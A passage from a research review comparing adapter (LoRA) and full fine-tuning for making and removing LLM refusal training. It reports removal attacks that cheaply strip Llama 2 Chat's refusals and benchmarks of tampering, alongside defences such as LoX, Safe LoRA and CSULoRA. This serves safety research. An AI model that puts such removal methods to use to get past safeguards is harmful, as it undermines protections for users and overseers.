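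A high-rank update can also be shallow. For example, an update could give each of 100 kinds of harmful request its own input direction and refusal phrase, but act only just before the first word of the response. It would need rank 100 but change only how responses open.

Real models show similar mismatches. The refusal updates that Xue and Mirzasoleiman got from full fine-tuning had high stable ranks, although a single direction can control refusals in many chat models. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) improves each response as the model generates it, without training the model. The resulting divergence is spread evenly over all token positions, so the effect on outputs is deep even though the weight update is zero.

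### Whether adapters could be the cause

Qi and colleagues' token comparison and Wei and colleagues' weight edits both rely on Llama 2 Chat. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Its largest model then generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and Meta trained every model size on those answers. Meta added PPO in the last rounds. The paper mentions no adapters for these stages, and the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, 0.00002, is typical of full fine-tuning, so Meta almost certainly updated every weight.

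Shallow refusals, a small safety-critical region and a single refusal direction can therefore all arise without a rank limit. The data and objective explain the shallow outputs better, because researchers made the effect deeper by changing them. Meta's KL penalty may also have contributed. It adds up the divergence over all the tokens of a response, so a model that changes only its opening words incurs almost no further penalty after them, because the base model would continue the refusal in much the same way.

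Adapters could still make shallowness worse. A direct test would train one base model on the same refusals at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, then compare the divergence at each token and how the models respond when the start of the answer is supplied. No one seems to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from Coalson and Hong's adapter-trained Qwen model, which rarely complied even when an attacker wrote the start of the answer, so an adapter can support deep refusals when training requires them.

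## Experiments that remove safety training

A little further training is often enough to remove a model's refusals. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They trained adapters on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, using one GPU and less than $200. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 95% and the retrained one refused 0.6%. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the retrained model refused about 1%. It scored a point higher than the original on each of two general tests, so removing the refusals did not visibly reduce its ability.

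The retrained model also answered most of 103 requests involving copyright, a category not in the training data. But these tests count refusals, so they don't measure how much the answers would help someone with harmful aims.

Later models have not been much harder to retrain. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary adapter training on only 10 harmful examples caused widespread failures in models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In *TamperBench*, Hossain (2026) tested 21 open models, some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Hossain tuned each attack's settings for each model, and the defences built in during safety training largely failed. A defence tested against an attack at only one fixed setting may therefore look stronger than it is.

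### What a low-rank removal shows

These results show that a low-rank update can undo safety training, but not that the safety training was itself low-rank or that a higher rank would have made it last. Lermen and colleagues used an adapter to undo Llama 2 Chat's safety training, which was almost certainly done without a rank limit.

A low-rank change can undo the effect of a high-rank one. Suppose safety training updates the first layer of a two-layer model to detect 2,000 kinds of harmful request, each with its own input and output direction. That update has rank 2,000. If the second layer maps all 2,000 signals to one refusal direction, an attacker can erase that direction with a rank-1 change to the second layer. This removes every refusal, even though the first layer still detects all the harmful requests.

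If a developer adds refusals with a rank-8 adapter, subtracting the adapter is also a rank-8 update, and it restores the original model exactly. A low-rank update can therefore always remove low-rank safety training, which isn't guaranteed for high-rank safety training. Although this update exists, an attacker without a copy of the original model would still have to find it by training, and that might take more or less effort than removing refusals added by full fine-tuning.

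Lermen and colleagues hope that future techniques could guarantee resistance to adapters "up to a certain rank". For the reason above, a safety fine-tune made with a rank-8 adapter could never be guaranteed to resist adapters of rank 8 or higher, if the attacker can adapt the same matrices. For other models, a guarantee might be possible. It would have some value even if it didn't cover full fine-tuning, which needs far more memory. Lermen and colleagues put the memory needed to train an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 80 gigabytes, with the frozen weights compressed. The usual rule of thumb for full fine-tuning gives about 1,120 gigabytes.

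### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If refusals depend on a small share of the weights, a natural defence is to stop those weights from changing. Wei and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They froze the weights that mattered most for refusals and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusals even without any harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests:

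| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against the smallest fine-tune, but only when a large part of the model was frozen. Against fine-tunes on 50 or 100 examples, it made almost no difference until two thirds of the weights were frozen, and even then it helped little. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. They did not trace such a pathway, but the two-layer example shows why one could exist, since the attack in that example leaves the first layer's safety update unchanged.

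A developer who publishes the weights also cannot make others keep them frozen, so this defence would suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own servers. The same is true of the defence in *RefusalGuard*, which penalises changes during fine-tuning to the directions that control refusal. It kept the attack success rate below 3% on Gemma 2 9B, but only because the researchers controlled the training.

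### Accidental loss of refusals

Many developers who weaken a model's refusals do so by accident, while teaching it something else. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared adapters with full fine-tuning as causes of this. They studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its developers built it by fine-tuning Vicuna, a text-only chat model, on instructions that mostly had nothing to do with safety. A classifier nevertheless flagged 247 of the training examples as harmful, so Zong and colleagues removed these and retrained the models. They tested all versions on text alone. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

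| Model | AdvBench | Harmful prompts in XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, before image training | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, original data | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| Adapter, original data | 10.6 | 31.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 5.8 | 22.5 |
| Adapter, cleaned data | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| Vicuna 13B, before image training | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Full fine-tuning, original data | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Adapter, original data | 4.4 | 14.5 |
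| Full fine-tuning, cleaned data | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Adapter, cleaned data | 1.0 | 10.5 |

With the original data, adapters were less safe in every comparison. With the cleaned data, the gap closed on AdvBench for both models and on XSTest for the smaller one. The larger model still had a 4-point gap on XSTest, but that is only 8 responses to 200 harmful prompts and could be chance. Cleaning the data did not bring either model back to Vicuna's level of safety.

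Zong and colleagues think that adapters learn more readily from a small amount of data and therefore absorbed the few harmful examples more fully. Adapters also usually train at a higher learning rate, which could have the same effect. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) used adapters to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions at different learning rates. At a suitable rate, the attack success rate rose by only about 3 points. Higher learning rates removed more of the refusals but also badly damaged the model's usefulness.

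Other comparisons favour adapters. *LSSF* (2026), which proposes a way to restore refusals after fine-tuning, found Llama 3.1 8B more sensitive to full fine-tuning than to adapter training. *SPQR* (2025) tested image generators after further training on harmless data. Adapters generally damaged the generators' safety less than full fine-tuning did, and rank 4 preserved more safety than ranks 8 and 16. The researchers attribute this to low-rank adapters being able to disturb the model in fewer directions.

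These findings may be compatible with those of Zong and colleagues. On harmless data, a restricted update could leave refusals largely unchanged, while on data with a few harmful examples, a fast-learning adapter could learn from them sooner. No one seems to have tested this by varying the data, the rank and the learning rate separately in one model. When all the data are harmful, the choice of method hardly matters. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, training on such data raised the attack success rate of Llama 2 Chat from 3.0% to 95.8% with adapters and to 95.5% with full fine-tuning.

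The training data make a much larger difference than the choice between the two methods, which differ by only a few points. In *SafeTuneBed* (2025), the attack success rate after adapter training was 13% with harmless data and over 62% with the highest share of harmful data. But *SaLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA weakened refusals in every model tested, even when the dataset contained nothing harmful.

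### Strengthening refusals before release

Some defences make use of the low-rank structure of safety training. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, strengthen a model's refusals before anyone else can fine-tune it. They take ΔW, the update from safety training, and keep only its k strongest output directions. They then add that part to the model a second time, multiplied by a constant α:

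W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α × (the part of ΔW in its k strongest directions)

For an update with singular values 4, 2 and 1, setting k = 1 and α = 1.25 would raise the 4 to 9 and leave the others unchanged. The method needs no further training.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B for safety with direct preference optimisation on 65,600 comparisons. To choose k, they looked for the smallest number of directions that could reproduce the effect of the whole update. Adding only the six strongest directions of each matrix's update to the base model brought its attack success rate to within 1 percentage point of the safety-trained model's. A rank-6 adapter could therefore represent nearly all the refusals this training produced, at least on plainly worded requests.

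With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the model held up much better under later fine-tuning:

| Later fine-tuning | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 11% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% |
| Training to change the model's identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Harmful examples only | 63% | 9% |

The LoX model lost little usefulness. After the maths training, it solved 36.5% of problems, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary model. After training on Dolly, its helpfulness score was slightly higher than the ordinary model's, at 2.23 against 2.07.

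LoX was less reliable in other tests. On a model safety-trained with only 22,500 comparisons, it raised the success of the identity attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the attack success rate after Alpaca training by only 3 points, from 80% to 77% in one version and from 69% to 66% in another. One Mistral model produced nonsense at the usual α, so the researchers reduced α to 0.5.

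Stronger fine-tuning also made LoX less effective. When Perin and colleagues trained longer on Dolly and kept the most helpful version of each model, the attack success rate was 33% with LoX and 60% without it. At the highest learning rate they tried on the maths problems, LoX gave no benefit. Their explanation is that safety training leaves the model close to a boundary beyond which it stops refusing, and that LoX moves it further from this boundary. If so, an attacker needs stronger fine-tuning to stop the model refusing, but can still do it.

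The amount of safety data mattered as well. With 65,600 comparisons instead of 22,500, the attack success rate after maths training fell from 47% to 11% in one set of tests and from 33% to 15% in another. All these models used the same training method, so a study of rank would have to hold the amount of safety data fixed to separate the effect of rank from the effect of data.

### Correcting an adapter after training

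Safe LoRA, the method that Hsu and colleagues introduced, works at the other end, on an adapter that someone has already trained. It subtracts the weights of the base model from those of the chat model and treats the difference, V, as a guide to which directions are safe. If an adapter's update to a matrix points too far away from V, the method replaces the update with

ΔW_safe = (V Vᵀ / ‖V‖) ΔW

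where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This keeps only changes whose outputs lie in directions that chat training also used.

Llama 2 Chat had an attack success rate of 95.8% after training on harmful examples alone. Safe LoRA returned the rate to its original 3.0%, and the model's conversation score was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 before the training. Deleting the adapter would have had nearly the same effect, so a better test is an adapter that has also learned something useful. Hsu and colleagues trained one on dialogue summaries with some harmful examples mixed in. The summary score rose from 34% to 50.7%, and the attack success rate rose to 45.5%. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate to 8.8% and kept the summary score at 49.8%.

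Part of this effect may come from weakening the adapter rather than from choosing safe directions, because the formula rescales the update as well as projecting it. For example, if V had 100 singular values of 1 and the rest were 0, ‖V‖ would be 10, and even changes entirely within V's directions would shrink to a tenth of their size.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, use the same difference V but correct the adapter more gradually. They find the main input and output directions of V and split the adapter's update into four parts, according to whether each part's inputs and outputs lie in those directions. The part that fits on both sides stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

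1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E_part / (E_fit + 0.05 × E_total)

and E stands for the sum of squared entries. Suppose 10% of the update's squared size fits on both sides, 20% fits only on the input side, 20% only on the output side and 50% on neither. The part that fits on neither side would keep 23% of its strength, and the two that fit on one side would keep 43%.

They tested this on adapters trained to follow detailed instructions, with 5% harmful examples in the data, and compared it with Safe LoRA:

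| Model | Version | Attack success | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before fine-tuning | 2.7% | 73.6% |
| | Ordinary adapter | 60.6% | 83.0% |
| | Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% |
| | CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Before fine-tuning | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| | Ordinary adapter | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| | Safe LoRA | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| | CSULoRA | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA removed nearly all the harm in both models. On Llama it also lost 3.8 of the 9.4 points gained from fine-tuning, but on Gemma it lost none. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but not at all on Llama. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran it at its default threshold, which determines how many matrices it corrects, so it might have worked on Llama with a better threshold. They tested two small models and counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack.

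Both methods assume that the difference between a base model and its chat version identifies safe directions. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest of these directions affect maths ability as well as harmfulness, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that the directions are only a rough guide. Neither method stops an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker can leave out the correction. The methods help people who want to keep the refusals but don't fully trust their training data.

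### The missing comparison

None of these experiments tests whether safety training with adapters is easier to remove. To test this, researchers would train copies of one base model on the same safety data, using adapters of several ranks and full fine-tuning, each at its own best learning rate. The copies would need to be about equally safe before removal began. Researchers would then apply the same removal method to each copy and record how much training it took for the attack success rate to pass some level, such as 50%. They would have to repeat this with several seeds, removing the safety training both with adapters and with full fine-tuning.

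No one appears to have published this comparison, though suitable models are not hard to make. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used both rank-1 adapters and full fine-tuning to train reasoning models to refuse, and reached about the same level of safety with each. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* also compares the two methods, using 4,000 jailbreak examples as the safety data.

The nearest substitute comes from Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, who studied models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. Safety there mostly means taking care rather than refusing. One task asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much, and a safe model asks before it changes the record. Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to be safe, then trained them to be helpful, and measured how much of the safety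 survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

Persistence is the share of safety training's gain over helpfulness training alone that remains when a model receives both in turn. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.2 out of 3, safety training alone gave 2.7 and both in turn gave 2.46, persistence would be (2.46 − 1.2)/(2.7 − 1.2) = 84%. Measured persistence averaged 84% with rank-16 adapters and was 80% to 92% with rank-64 adapters, so a fourfold increase in rank made no clear difference.

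The study used the same rank in both stages, so a higher rank gave the first stage more freedom to instil the safety training and the second more freedom to undo it. These two effects could cancel out. The second stage's data rewarded helpfulness rather than harm, so it was not an attack. Plaut wanted to include full fine-tuning but did not have enough memory. Plaut also mentions that ineffective helpfulness training could also explain the high persistence.

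*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained adapters using probes, small classifiers that detect harmful content in a model's internal vectors. The resulting models rarely refuse harmful requests and tend to reinterpret them as harmless, for example by answering a question about bombs with a food recipe. This made them much more resistant to an attack that erases the refusal direction, but later fine-tuning removed the safe behaviour, even when the data were harmless. The researchers suggest that the adapter's small update is easy to override, but they didn't train a fully fine-tuned version to test this. Because the two removal methods had different results, a comparison of ranks that used only one of them could give the wrong answer.
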